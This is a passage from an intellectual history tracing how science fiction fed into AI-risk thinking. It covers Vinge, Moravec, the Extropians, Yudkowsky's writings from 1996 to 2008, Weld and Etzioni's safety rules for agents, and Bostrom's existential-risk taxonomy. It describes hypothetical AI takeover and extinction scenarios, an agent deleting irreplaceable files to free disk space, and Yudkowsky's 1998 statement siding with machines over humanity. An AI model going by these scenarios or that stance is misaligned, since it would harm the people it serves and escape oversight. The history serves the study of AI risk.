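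Vinge objected to rules like Asimov's because he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine. He did not argue that engineers would write the rules badly, as Speedy's makers had in *Runaround*. He still found "the Asimov dream" wonderful, and described it as a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities.

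The same reasoning led him to reject a ban. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", he wrote, progress would continue. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

This threat model is partly institutional. States and companies build something they fear because they fear one another more, much as the rival governments do in *Colossus*. Nobody has to be wicked or incompetent, and the machines don't have to misread an order. The engineer-hero can't solve the problem with a safer design, because whoever adopts it loses ground to competitors.

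Vinge dealt with politics in one paragraph and did not discuss treaties or inspections, though governments that were all in deadly fear of a machine would have a strong reason to inspect one another's laboratories. His example of a law against thinking machines came from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, which had run as a serial in *Analog*. The ban in *Dune* has lasted for thousands of years, so the example suggests, if anything, that a prohibition could work. A novel is weak evidence, but Vinge gave no historical case of a prohibition failing.

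Vinge also noticed dangers from people with power. One of his informal reviewers warned that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that in politics, software for running meetings would simply strengthen whoever made the rules. He also expected automation to leave truly productive work to an ever smaller group. He discussed these dangers only briefly and did not suggest any law or institution to deal with them.

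Vinge's hopes depended on how the singularity began. He compared it to an avalanche, which a small push may start in one direction or another, though he admitted that people might not know which push was right. He had hoped that enhancing people would be safer than building machines, but could not convince himself of it. He thought a mind built from scratch might even be kinder than a human mind, which grew out of millions of years of animal competition.

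Vinge also argued in the essay that the future after the singularity is unknowable because the old models would fail, yet he listed extinction and a kind of servitude among the possible outcomes. He avoided this contradiction by offering analogies instead of predictions. Anyone who accepts his view has little reason to plan laws for the world after the singularity. But the competition he described happens before it, among companies and governments that people already know how to regulate.

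Nine of the thirty sources Vinge listed are fiction, and three first appeared in *Analog*. He used Greg Bear's "Blood Music" to illustrate changes that take only hours, and a Larry Niven story to show how boring immortality could become. The list shows that he had science fiction in mind as he wrote, although it includes nothing by Gibson.

The argument didn't need most of its science fiction references. The version reprinted that winter in *Whole Earth Review* as *Technological Singularity* leaves out *Dune* and no longer mentions Asimov by name. It makes the same case against bans and built-in rules, presented as a point about competition. Someone who read only this version could have learned about the danger without noticing how much of the original discussion had taken place among novelists.

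### What Moravec published in *Analog*

Vinge relied partly on Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose work appeared in the same volume of NASA proceedings, for his dates. Moravec's own list of publications includes two *Analog* articles, from February 1979 and January 1992, both published after Campbell's death. Moravec also wrote for anthologies edited by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, and published "Souls in Silicon" in *Omni* with Frederik Pohl, who co-wrote *The Space Merchants*. He gave a set of speculative pieces the title "Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction" in February 1988, and Harvard University Press published his book *Mind Children* that October.

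The 1979 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* began as a complaint that Moravec's computer was too slow. He was a doctoral student at Stanford trying to make a robot see. He estimated that human vision applies 10,000 simple operations to a million-point image every second, while his machine needed 160 seconds to apply one operation to such an image. That made the machine 1.6 million times too slow, but he reduced the gap to about 100,000-fold because a computer might not have to apply every operation to every part of the picture. For human performance as a whole, he used a million-fold gap, which he thought hardware could close in ten years.

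He then predicted that machines would work as programmers and engineers and improve their own designs. No matter how benevolent their makers made them, "homo sapiens will simply be outclassed." Societies with more machines and fewer people would grow faster, especially in space, where supplying people with air and gravity is expensive. Humans would become "a parasitic drag" on the machines, and the human share of the population would shrink towards zero.

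Moravec did not offer this as a warning. He thought the machines could preserve human culture, and that trying to hold them back would be suicidal in the long run, because an asteroid or a virus would eventually arrive. People could keep up, he thought, by moving their minds into computers. He imagined a surgeon replacing the brain one small clump of neurons at a time while the fully awake patient pressed a button to check that nothing felt different.

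Moravec's "parasitic drag" recalls the ending of Campbell's *The Last Evolution*, but there is no evidence that he had read the story. The *Analog* articles are evidence that ideas moved in the other direction, from a laboratory to the magazine's readers. Moravec had become more cautious about timing by the time he wrote *The Universal Robot* in 1991, which *Analog* published in January 1992. He compared the best computer-controlled robots with simple invertebrates and hoped that robots would have the abilities of a reptile within a decade.

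Moravec had described the effect of competition fourteen years before Vinge's essay. Vinge cited *Mind Children*, but for its estimates of computing power, so he may have taken the argument about competition from Moravec, or both may have reached it through their interest in evolution.

| | "True Names", 1981 | Moravec, 1979 | Vinge, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the machine? | A security agency, which forgets about it | Researchers, then the machines | Competing countries and companies, or nobody on purpose |
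| What is the source of danger? | A program that keeps expanding | Machines that cost less and multiply faster | Superior intelligence, and rivalry that rewards unsafe designs |
| How fast does it come? | Slowly, while nobody notices | Human-level machines in ten years, then a long decline | By 2030, then within days or months |
| What goes wrong? | It almost takes over the network | People dwindle away | People lose control and may die out |
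| Who can fix it? | Two hackers | Nobody, though people can join the machines | Nobody, though people may influence how it starts |

The last row fits the hypothesis poorly. Vinge and Moravec both wrote for Campbell's old magazine and had technical careers, so by that hypothesis they should have expected an engineer to solve the problem, but neither did in his essays. Vinge also named competition as a cause, though neither he nor Moravec expected any help from governments.

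### The Extropians

Vinge's most enthusiastic readers included the Extropians. In 1988 Max More, a British philosopher born Max O'Connor, and Tom W. Bell started a magazine called *Extropy* while they were students at the University of Southern California. They later helped to run an institute and an email list. According to *Cosmos-Politanism*, a history by the political theorists Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier (2024), the list became a meeting place for transhumanists across the West.

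More and his co-founder defined their philosophy as transhumanism combined with libertarianism. More drew on Friedrich Nietzsche, the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand. He regarded the free market as the most efficient way for people to coordinate, and economic success as a sign of moral superiority. He objected to libertarian parties because he thought politics should concern individual behaviour. Some members would have kept a minimal state, but Bell and Taillandier find that most wanted to replace it completely, with private firms providing police, money and national defence. Tom W. Bell proposed a community called Extropia on the high seas, and More hoped for better opportunities in space.

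Someone with these views could easily see a government with a powerful AI as a threat, but would find it harder to see a company with the same AI that way, since private companies were supposed to replace the government.

In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) distinguishes three futures in transhumanist writing, each with its own idea of what drives history. In the Promethean future, individuals use technology to remake themselves without limit. The spontaneous future relies on markets to organise knowledge that no planner could have. In the scalar future, rational choice means adding up everyone's interests over a very long time. The Extropians' own statements fit the first two best. Vinge's singularity fits none of the three well, because competition carries people towards a result none of them chose. Taillandier connects all three futures with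 attempts to remake liberalism after the Second World War, which suggests an origin well outside the science fiction magazines.

### What they took from cyberpunk

The Extropians liked hackers, networks and freedom from governments, all of which appear in cyberpunk. They may have accepted those parts of the genre and ignored its warnings about corporations. Some of the archive of their mailing list survives, so researchers can partly test this idea.

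In October 1997 More, in *Extropian Principles reading list*, recommended nineteen works of fiction. Resistance to authority is easy to find among them:

- In Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, an inventor persuades the most capable people to withdraw from a society that officials are ruining.
- Eric Frank Russell's *The Great Explosion* sends officials from Earth to a planet whose people calmly refuse to obey them.
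- The colonists in James Hogan's *Voyage from Yesteryear* live without rulers and outlast a military expedition.
- L. Neil Smith's *The Probability Broach* takes a detective to a version of North America with almost no government.
- Vinge's "The Ungoverned" leaves defence to private police firms and a heavily armed farmer.

*Atlas Shrugged* is the closest of these to the hypothesis. Its hero has invented a revolutionary motor, and his enemies want to control what he makes. Rand's bad businessmen do their damage through political favours. The novel is an engineer-hero story with a clear lesson about the state, and it did not come from Campbell's magazine.

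For cyberpunk, the list has "True Names", Bruce Sterling's *Schismatrix* and Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age*, in which voluntary tribes have largely replaced nations, but neither *Neuromancer* nor *Snow Crash*. Because More left out *Neuromancer* altogether, he wasn't recommending Gibson's hackers while omitting his corporation. Most members had probably heard of the novel, but the list doesn't show what they thought of it.

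Many of the other choices, including books by Robert Heinlein and Greg Egan, are about long life, altered brains and minds running on computers, and have little to do with hackers or companies. When Anders Sandberg (1998), a Swedish transhumanist, suggested science fiction to the list the following August, he called *Schismatrix* "THE transhuman space opera" and chose Bear's *Blood Music* as one of the few real stories about the singularity. Members seem to have often read cyberpunk for its changed human beings, and to have been less interested in who owned the technology.

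Their politics probably influenced their choice of books more than the reverse. More and Bell had combined transhumanism with libertarianism nine years before this list, though some of the novels may have influenced them when they were younger. The members did not all agree. The Australian novelist Damien Broderick (1997) warned that Rand's name would drive some newcomers away at once, although he had been devoted to her fiction when he was about twenty.

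The Extropians also overlapped with the cypherpunks, programmers who wanted strong encryption to protect people from governments. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* places Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, who all worked on early ideas for digital money, on the Extropian list. The post is not a cautious source, since it compares the list's brain power to that of ancient Athens, but Bell and Taillandier also cite Szabo among the Extropians who hoped to escape the state in cyberspace. Vinge's "True Names" was a text both groups could share, and its 2001 reissue included an essay on "crypto anarchy" by Timothy May, a founder of the cypherpunks. In "True Names", federal agents gain power over hackers by learning their names, so encryption is an obvious defence, but it offers little protection against an employer or a monopoly that people have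 to deal with openly.

AI was only one of the list's interests. While preparing his recommendations, More admitted that he had no good book on AI. Peter McCluskey (1997) suggested Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which More had already rejected. Novelists also talked directly on the list with people who would later write about AI risk. In September 1997, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), who had just turned eighteen, asked Broderick to recommend a book on writing technique because he might want to write science fiction himself.

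One member who replied to More's list chose between the two threat models, perhaps without realising it. In Egan's *Quarantine*, an organisation captures a private detective and alters his brain so that he is sincerely loyal to it. He and others in his position later reason their way around that loyalty. The member praised the novel as "a technical study of why you can't control humans or Powers" by giving them arbitrary goals. "Powers" was Vinge's word for superhuman minds in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The member took from the novel a lesson about controlling a superintelligence, though it could equally have prompted a warning about employers who alter their employees' brains.

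## Yudkowsky's turn from hope to warning, 1996 to 2008

In September 1997, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked a novelist on the Extropians' mailing list how to learn to write science fiction. At the time, he wanted superhuman AI to arrive as soon as possible. According to Konstantinou in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, he had no degree and founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 hoping to bring about the singularity. By 2004, he was warning that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. His posts and papers from those years survive, and in 2008 he wrote a series of essays about his own mistakes.

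### The engineers and their enemies

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) singled out one book from his childhood, Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, which he read when he was nine. Pournelle wrote for *Analog* and in 1973 won the first Campbell award for new writers. The book is a collection of essays on science and technology, and Yudkowsky remembered it as a reply to people who predicted famine and exhausted resources, or who wanted to regulate nuclear power "into oblivion".

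He took from it a picture of history as a recurring battle between scientists and engineers and the people who opposed them. In this picture, the scientists and engineers had raised living standards since the Dark Ages, making society rich enough for democracy and the end of slavery. Their opponents were theologians, elderly politicians, interest groups with something to lose, and people who feared what they didn't understand. Others claimed a middle position, saying that technology does good when it is properly regulated. Yudkowsky thought they were posing. He accused them of setting up "solemn-looking bureaucratic committees" to show off their caution, and asked whether humanity would have done better with a committee to oversee fire.

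His opponents closely resemble the villains of the old inventor stories, who fear and obstruct progress. A boy who saw history this way would be unlikely to ask a regulator for help with a dangerous machine, so on this point his testimony strongly supports the hypothesis. He kept this attitude after he changed his mind about AI. In the same essay, he cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000.

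A reader called wumpus objected that the estimate leaves out all the worthless medicines that nobody tries to sell because they would never pass. Another reader, Emiya, objected to generalising from medicine to all technology. Emiya's point is hard to answer, because a government can withdraw a harmful drug after the first deaths, while Yudkowsky himself believed by then that one mistake with AI could kill everyone.

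The same upbringing counts against the rest of the hypothesis. Yudkowsky learned from Pournelle to distrust anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits, not to fear a runaway machine. He wrote that he had started out "allergized" to such talk, and he might have worried sooner if he had read less of this kind of writing. The book's influence is also hard to separate from his family's. His father, a physicist, used to say that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry, so Yudkowsky may have liked Pournelle because he already agreed with him.

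### Page 47

In the mailing-list post *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) described how he discovered Vernor Vinge. He had grown up wanting to upload his mind, build his own planet and explore the galaxy. Then he borrowed Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library. On page 47 he read that human history would reach a point where "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He thought Vinge was right, and decided on the spot to devote his life to the subject. Within months, in 1996, he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity".

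The sentence on page 47 comes from Vinge's note to "Bookworm, Run!", in which he also told the story of Campbell's rejection letter. The idea that nobody can write the thoughts of a mind far more intelligent than their own therefore has a documented path from Campbell through Vinge to Yudkowsky. It has little to do with the engineer-hero, who succeeds because he can work out what the machine is thinking.

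The post is good evidence because Yudkowsky wrote it only about two years after the event. It also shows his view of the danger at the time. He had at first been sure that "the Powers will be ethical", using Vinge's word for superhuman minds, and that he would therefore survive and become one of them. By 1998 he still expected them to be ethical but no longer thought this would stop them "taking us apart for spare atoms". He found that acceptable and asked, "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater". Konstantinou quotes another statement from that year, in which Yudkowsky wrote, "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them."

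Yudkowsky's picture of what the machine might do hardly changed, since the atoms reappear in his later warnings about unfriendly AI. But he no longer believed that a more intelligent mind would have good reasons for doing it.

### Full steam ahead

In Yudkowsky's later account, his first doubt came from an argument about nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998. Other technophiles said that people could easily defend themselves against weapons built atom by atom, for example behind walls of artificial diamond. He replied that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear weapon and that attack had beaten defence since 1945. He added that people could not even secure computer networks, where they can observe and control every one and zero. By the end of the debate he had noticed that all intelligent life from Earth might die out. Until then he had thought that only individual lives were at stake.

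Yudkowsky responded by keeping his plan and changing the reason for it. He decided to push ahead with AI at full speed so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. In 2008 he saw this as the typical human failure of accepting an alarming fact but changing as few other beliefs as possible.

A reader, Lara Foster, asked why he hadn't considered regulation. She expected a smaller accident to come first, perhaps a poisoned water supply, after which governments would impose strict controls. Another reader, Zubon, replied that a machine that copies itself every six minutes doubles ten times an hour, so one becomes about a thousand after one hour, a million after two and a billion after three. Zubon concluded that this left "not a lot of time for regulation". Foster replied that nobody had any reason to build a machine able to eat whatever was near it.

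The larger reversal came later. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that at sixteen he had made a huge philosophical blunder about how morality works, concluding that he only needed to create a powerful self-improving process "and wave it cheerily on its way". He did not admit that there was a problem until he was twenty, around 1999 or 2000. In this account, he did not attribute the change to any story.

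Yudkowsky also refused to blame his reading for his years of optimism. He wrote that Pournelle had often said that in space, a person who is careless with a pressure suit just once will die. The warning hadn't seemed important because such deaths happened to minor figures, and "the main character didn't usually die halfway through". By this account Pournelle's advice was sound, but the form of the stories seems to have mattered. A writer who needs the hero until the last page can't easily show that one mistake ends everything, and in *Runaround* Powell comes close to death but survives.

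Yudkowsky wrote this account a decade after the events, in a series meant to teach people to reason better, a project that Henry Farrell has compared with dianetics. The account may be tidier than what happened. The 1998 post supports its outline, but shows that by that September Yudkowsky had another reason to hurry AI besides protecting people from nanotechnology. He thought the singularity was worth reaching even if nobody survived it.

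### A scale for readers of science fiction

In 1999 Yudkowsky published a scale of "future shock levels", which sorted people by the technologies they could contemplate calmly:

- **Level 0** is the average person, comfortable with existing technology.
- **Level 1** includes programmers and readers of *Wired* magazine, who can accept virtual reality and living to a hundred.
- **Level 2** is the average science fiction fan, ready for medical immortality and travel between planets.
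- **Level 3** is for Extropians and other transhumanists, who discuss nanotechnology and minds running on computers.
- **Level 4** is for people who can face the singularity itself.

Yudkowsky later complained on the Extropians' list that people were using the levels to describe what fascinated them, when he had meant to measure what someone could accept calmly. He put New Age believers at about minus three because pyramids still impressed them. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* recommended the scale, or something very like it, as a tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate spreading of ideas. It suggested rewording the most extreme ideas to suit newcomers.

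Science fiction fans rank above programmers on this scale because they have practice hearing strange ideas without being shocked. But staying calm about an idea is a poor guide to whether it is true. In *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a discussion on LessWrong, a former believer in the singularity said he could talk comfortably about any scenario without expecting it to happen. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky later dismissed the inference "I shock you therefore I'm right".

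The scale also measures only how exotic a technology is. The government in Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* oppresses people with databases, a technology that a person at level 0 could contemplate calmly. Someone who moves up the scale in search of more serious subjects will stop considering that kind of danger. Yudkowsky named his next mailing list SL4, after the scale's highest level.

### Designing a friendly machine

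In April 2001 Yudkowsky sent the Extropians a draft of a book-length plan for what he called Friendly AI, AI that would benefit people and not harm them. In the finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he assumed that something like Good's intelligence explosion could happen very quickly. If it did, no one could control the AI by force or rely on its ignorance, so its designers would have to give it the right goals beforehand.

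Yudkowsky was still hopeful that an AI could be trusted with power. He argued that people abuse power because evolution rewarded ancestors who did, and that a designed mind need not share this tendency. He saw no good reason why a friendly AI should not "race at maximum speed to superintelligence". He was also fairly relaxed about machines that take instructions too literally. He discussed an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, and turns the whole solar system into computers to do it. He pointed out that everyone who hears the example knows at once that this is unfriendly. If designers could give an AI the understanding behind that judgment, he argued, it would be able to make the same judgment.

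Yudkowsky worked out his ideas about the future of a friendly AI by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are software and live in independent communities called polises. He objected that Egan never explains why the polises stay at peace. If every new AI founded a polis with its own rules, he argued, most might be good, but sooner or later one would attack everyone who had no defence. He compared this to drawing cards until the ace of spades appears. If the player returns each card and reshuffles, the chance of having drawn the ace passes one half at the 36th draw and keeps rising towards certainty.

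With perfect defences, a ruling class could torture its own citizens and no outsider could stop it. Yudkowsky's preferred answer was a "Sysop", a single AI acting as the operating system of the solar system. It would leave people alone unless they tried to coerce someone.

Yudkowsky took seriously a question about government that he found in a science fiction novel. His answer was close to an old argument for having a state, but it gave the state's job to a machine, the Sysop. He added that the AI, not its programmers, should decide whether a Sysop was a good idea. He also dismissed the worry that the singularity would benefit only the rich, because he assumed that change would be fast. He wrote that only the rich would benefit only if change came slowly, since a superintelligence with nanotechnology would not care how many "green pieces of paper" anyone owned. It could offer every living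 person a six-billionth of the solar system.

The table of contents marks regulation and giving up the technology with minus signs, and "selective support" with a plus. Yudkowsky feared that people would choose bad policies because they wanted to escape danger altogether. In his example, one policy has a 5% chance of avoiding every danger but otherwise leads to a 90% risk of extinction, so its total risk is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. Another policy carries a flat 20% risk. He expected many people to prefer the first because it offers a chance of complete safety, although it is more than four times as dangerous. He made up these numbers, and someone who thinks a ban would usually work would choose different ones.

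By 2004 he was much gloomier. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he warned that programmers who trained an AI to make people smile might get one that covered the solar system with tiny smiling faces. He also argued that faster computers would keep lowering the skill needed to destroy humanity without making safety any easier. He rejected Asimov's Three Laws and every similar list because a short list would leave out most of people's hundreds of drives, and an AI that followed it perfectly would sacrifice whatever was missing.

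Yudkowsky's example of such an outcome was Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect life without regard for liberty. But he thought the story was too optimistic as a forecast ("Mostly, they're just gonna kill ya"), because anyone careless enough to choose those rules would probably bungle the programming as well.

His alternative was to have the AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so a helper who hands over box A has obeyed Fred without helping him. The AI would reason this way about what all of humanity would want, and act where those wishes agreed. It would also replace itself if it concluded that people, thinking clearly, would want some other system.

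Yudkowsky wrote that he had started thinking along these lines when he read *Diaspora*, and joked that readers could "blame the next billion years" on Egan. This is the strongest grade of evidence for influence, and he gave it within a few years of reading the book. However, the novel influenced his remedy, and it differs greatly from the stories about engineers in *Astounding*.

Yudkowsky drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in 2006 and published it in 2008 as a chapter in an academic book. It begins by warning that the greatest danger of AI is people deciding too early that they understand it. According to a leading textbook's summary, quoted in Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, he wanted designers to build in friendliness from the start. He also sorted remedies by how many people had to cooperate. A plan that needs everyone fails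 when one group defects, and a plan that needs a political majority may take decades. The remaining option was local effort, which requires enough talent and money in one place to solve the technical problem. He and the economist Robin Hanson debated how suddenly AI would improve, in exchanges later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

| | 1998 post | *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 | *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, 2004 | Global risk chapter, 2008 |
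|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the machine? | Hackers who want the singularity | A careful team, he hopes | Whoever is first, probably well-funded researchers | Researchers who think they understand AI |
| What is the source of danger? | Greater minds may need our atoms | Badly designed goals | A goal that misses what people care about | Goals with no place for people |
| How fast does it come? | He gives no date | Very quickly once AI improves itself | By an unknown deadline | Possibly in one sudden jump |
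| What goes wrong? | Humanity may die, which he accepts | An AI harms people, or attacks them | It fills the solar system with something worthless | Extinction as a side effect |
| Who can fix it? | Nobody needs to | Designers, then the friendly AI | Designers who hand the moral choice back to humanity | A small technical effort with enough money |

### Terrorists, Dennis and venture capital

Yudkowsky had thought about people who might misuse AI. He was often asked what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote one. In 2004 he replied that the solar system would fill with tiny copies of the Qur'an, because terrorists would make the same technical mistakes as everybody else. He was more afraid of "brilliant young well-intentioned" academics who had raised millions from investors, because he thought they were far more likely to build an AI first and the result would be just as bad.

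In Yudkowsky's account, the disaster would probably happen among investors and companies, through their blunders rather than their desire for profit. He reasoned that a builder's intentions matter only if the machine carries them out, and nobody yet knew how to make a superintelligence carry out anyone's intentions. He therefore considered arguments about whose values it should have a distraction, which he thought people enjoyed because shouting about politics feels like progress.

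The argument is sound if control is all or nothing, but much weaker if there is a long period in which AI obeys well enough to be useful. The electricity trader described earlier could make its owners rich for ten years without being safe to put in charge of a solar system, and during those years the owners' intentions would matter a great deal. Yudkowsky expected AI to pass through this period quickly, which explains why he gave it little attention at least as well as his childhood reading does.

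He also wrote rules for the builders. The programmers were to have no more say than anyone else. They could switch off a running system but must never steer it, since that would amount to taking over the world. An outsider he called the Last Judge might review the predicted result, but could only approve or reject it. He imagined a man called Dennis who sincerely thinks he should own everything. He then asked what general rule the rest of us would want an AI's builders to follow if we couldn't put our own names into it, and concluded that we would not choose a rule that gave Dennis what he wanted.

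Yudkowsky did not ignore abuse of power, as these safeguards show, but they are weak because only the programmers' conscience enforces them. No court or government inspects the work, and the investors are expected to put up with it. Norbert Wiener had similarly relied on the conscience of managers.

Yudkowsky also told a libertarian questioner that he had once wanted to rule out even the smallest effect on a person without consent, but was no longer sure. He did not want his readers to spend time on such questions, though. Anyone who wanted to argue on the SL4 list about what kind of world the AI would create first had to donate to the institute, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass until the singularity, but people could point out technical problems without donating.

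By then, Yudkowsky had encountered cyberpunk's murderous corporations. In the same paper, he recalled a role-playing game full of organ theft, mind-control drugs and "corporate assassinations". He remembered its remark that a respectable citizen of the following century might horrify even the game's hacker heroes. He took this as a lesson about moral change rather than about corporations, and used it to argue that a good future would shock us.

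### Keeping Asimov's question

Other researchers had already started from Asimov but dropped his rules. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) issued what they called a call to arms to make autonomous programs safe. In one of their examples, a software agent told to free up disk space succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up.

The two computer scientists turned parts of the First Law into rules for planning software. A "dont-disturb" rule, meant for safety, names a condition that the agent must never make false, even to carry out an order. If the condition holds at the start, it must also hold in every later state that the agent's actions produce. A "restore" rule, meant for tidiness, is weaker. It requires only that the condition hold again at the end, unless that would conflict with the order.

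Suppose the safety rule is that every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape, and the agent is considering deleting a paper. It checks each effect of the deletion against the rule. If the effect was already present at the start, the agent has done no new harm and can go ahead. If the harm would follow only in certain circumstances, it can prevent those circumstances. It can also satisfy the rule another way, here by copying the paper to tape. If none of this works, it must refuse to delete the paper and look for another plan.

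The method assumed that the agent knew everything relevant about its starting situation and that nothing else was changing the world. Weld and Etzioni could do little with Asimov's ban on letting people come to harm through inaction. An agent that obeyed it might give up useful work and spend all its time looking for accidents to prevent. Their paper drew at least one direct response, Pynadath and Tambe's *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001).

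Weld and Etzioni said they were exploring Asimov's question of how to stop our creations from harming us while they obey us. In their scheme, whoever sets up the agent decides what counts as harm. The directors of the electricity company could therefore leave out any rule about other people's heating, and their software would still meet the formal definition of safe.

The Singularity Institute used Asimov in a similar way when the film *I, Robot* came out in July 2004. That May, it had announced a website, *3 Laws Unsafe*, to "advance the Asimov tradition of deconstructing the 3 Laws". The site was to have articles, polls and a reading list. In *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, the institute's director, Emerson (2004), said that the film's constraints appeared "extremely dangerous" and offered the institute's technical research as an alternative.

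The campaign's organisers were right that Asimov had begun finding flaws in the Laws himself. Salon's *Mean machines* (2004) made the same point that summer and added the example of a robot standing in the Arctic. The robot could reason that it might carry food to a starving child in Africa, so it would break the First Law by staying where it was. The campaigners were looking for the flaw in the machine's instructions, as Powell does in *Runaround*. A large company makes the film's robots, but neither announcement mentions the manufacturer.

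### Evidence from things that never happened

Yudkowsky's fullest attack on the use of stories as evidence was *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, published in October 2007. He wrote that more than half the time, people responded to the subject of advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He argued that they treated the films like historical cases, as if the events had happened on another planet, even though they didn't believe them.

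Yudkowsky gave several reasons why fiction is a poor guide to the future. Storytellers choose events that are fun to watch, and humanity dying suddenly without a fight isn't. They also can't write "I don't know". A forecaster may give a weapon a 30% chance of being a sword and a 20% chance of being a crowbar, but a novelist has to choose one. A story therefore follows a single path with many details, each of which could have been different.

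Yudkowsky put this in terms of bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If the plot of *The Matrix* is one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰, it takes 98 bits to narrow the field to four. Nearly all the evidence is needed to find an idea that deserves attention, and a person who begins by asking whether the film will come true has skipped that step. The 100-bit figure is illustrative, but the point holds for any detailed story.

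Yudkowsky admitted making the mistake himself. Someone had cited a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't increase intelligence much. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending a fictional character's medical history.

Critics noticed a change of direction. In *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue*, Carrico (2008) quoted an acquaintance, Jim Fehlinger, as saying that some of the same people had taken the opposite position ten years earlier. The shock levels partly support his claim, since they treated reading science fiction as preparation. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the institute's introduction to the subject, used Hollywood's evil machines to explain the word "unFriendly". Fehlinger suspected that the futurists were resentful because leading novelists had not taken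 them seriously, and Carrico thought the two groups were competing for readers. Neither gave evidence for these motives. Yudkowsky replied in the comments with a link to his essay.

The essay also bears on the hypothesis because Yudkowsky described framing in it. He wrote that controlling the terms of a debate comes close to controlling its outcome, and that *The Matrix* leads people to ask who will win a war between humans and robots. He listed what such a discussion leaves out: the variety of possible minds, the importance of how AI begins, the unpredictable power of superior intelligence, and people who take the matter seriously and try to do something. He did not list the question of who owns the machine. In place of the robot armies he offered "a superintelligence snapping nanotechnological fingers", which is still a single machine acting against everyone.

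People who reject a story's answer may still keep asking its question. Weld and Etzioni discarded the Three Laws but kept asking how to make a machine obey without doing damage, and Yudkowsky mostly did the same. Wiener reached this question through the theory of feedback, so it may simply be a good one, and the other three's interest in it doesn't prove that the stories misled them. In 2004 Yudkowsky also asked who has the right to choose a superintelligence's goals, a question he had reached partly by reading Egan.

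## Bostrom and the case made without science fiction, 1997 to 2014

Eliezer Yudkowsky grew up on science fiction and later warned people not to reason from it. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who came to fear much the same kind of machine, says he hardly read any. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller that Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended. His example suggests that people didn't have to read science fiction to arrive at the idea of a rogue superintelligence.

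### What he says he read

In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile, Khatchadourian (2015) reported that Bostrom disliked science fiction. "I've never been keen on stories that just try to present 'wow' ideas," Bostrom told him. Bostrom thought that anyone could come up with an extreme idea, but that it was hard to find a good enough reason to change how likely one thinks it is.

Bostrom gave a similar answer later, when Raskin asked him in *Interview with Nick Bostrom* whether he had read science fiction when he was younger. "No," he replied. He said he had never really been that into it, although many of his friends and colleagues were "big science fiction aficionados". Until he was about fifteen he had no interest in books. Then he took home an anthology of nineteenth-century philosophers from the local library, and went on to read Schopenhauer and Nietzsche in German. He also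 said that *The Matrix* (1999) had not inspired the argument he drafted in 2001 that we may be living in a computer simulation.

Bostrom had a motive to keep his distance from the genre. He told Khatchadourian that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the subject of superintelligence, naming science fiction alongside popular media and retired physicists. He also knew the famous films. His institute had a poster of HAL 9000, and he related its logo, a black diamond, to the monolith in *2001*. Still, the two interviews agree, and his early papers support them. Nine of the thirty sources in Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay are fiction, while Bostrom discusses only one novel, Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in the main text of his 2002 paper on human extinction.

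### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that could end intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it might become. He sorted these risks into four groups:

- **Bangs** are sudden disasters that cause extinction.
- **Crunches** leave people alive but unable ever to develop into something more advanced.
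- **Shrieks** produce an advanced civilisation that achieves only a small part of what would have been desirable.
- **Whimpers** are slow changes that gradually destroy what people value.

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. His example of the superintelligence was nearly the same as Yudkowsky's from the year before, a machine that turns the solar system into a computer to solve a mathematical problem.

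The list also includes governments. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might take over the world and use surveillance or mind control to prevent any revolt, a scenario Bostrom discussed with reference to *Brave New World*. A small group might also control the first superintelligence, choose its goals and form a repressive world regime. The danger would then come from the people controlling the machine, and the future would reflect "only the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers".

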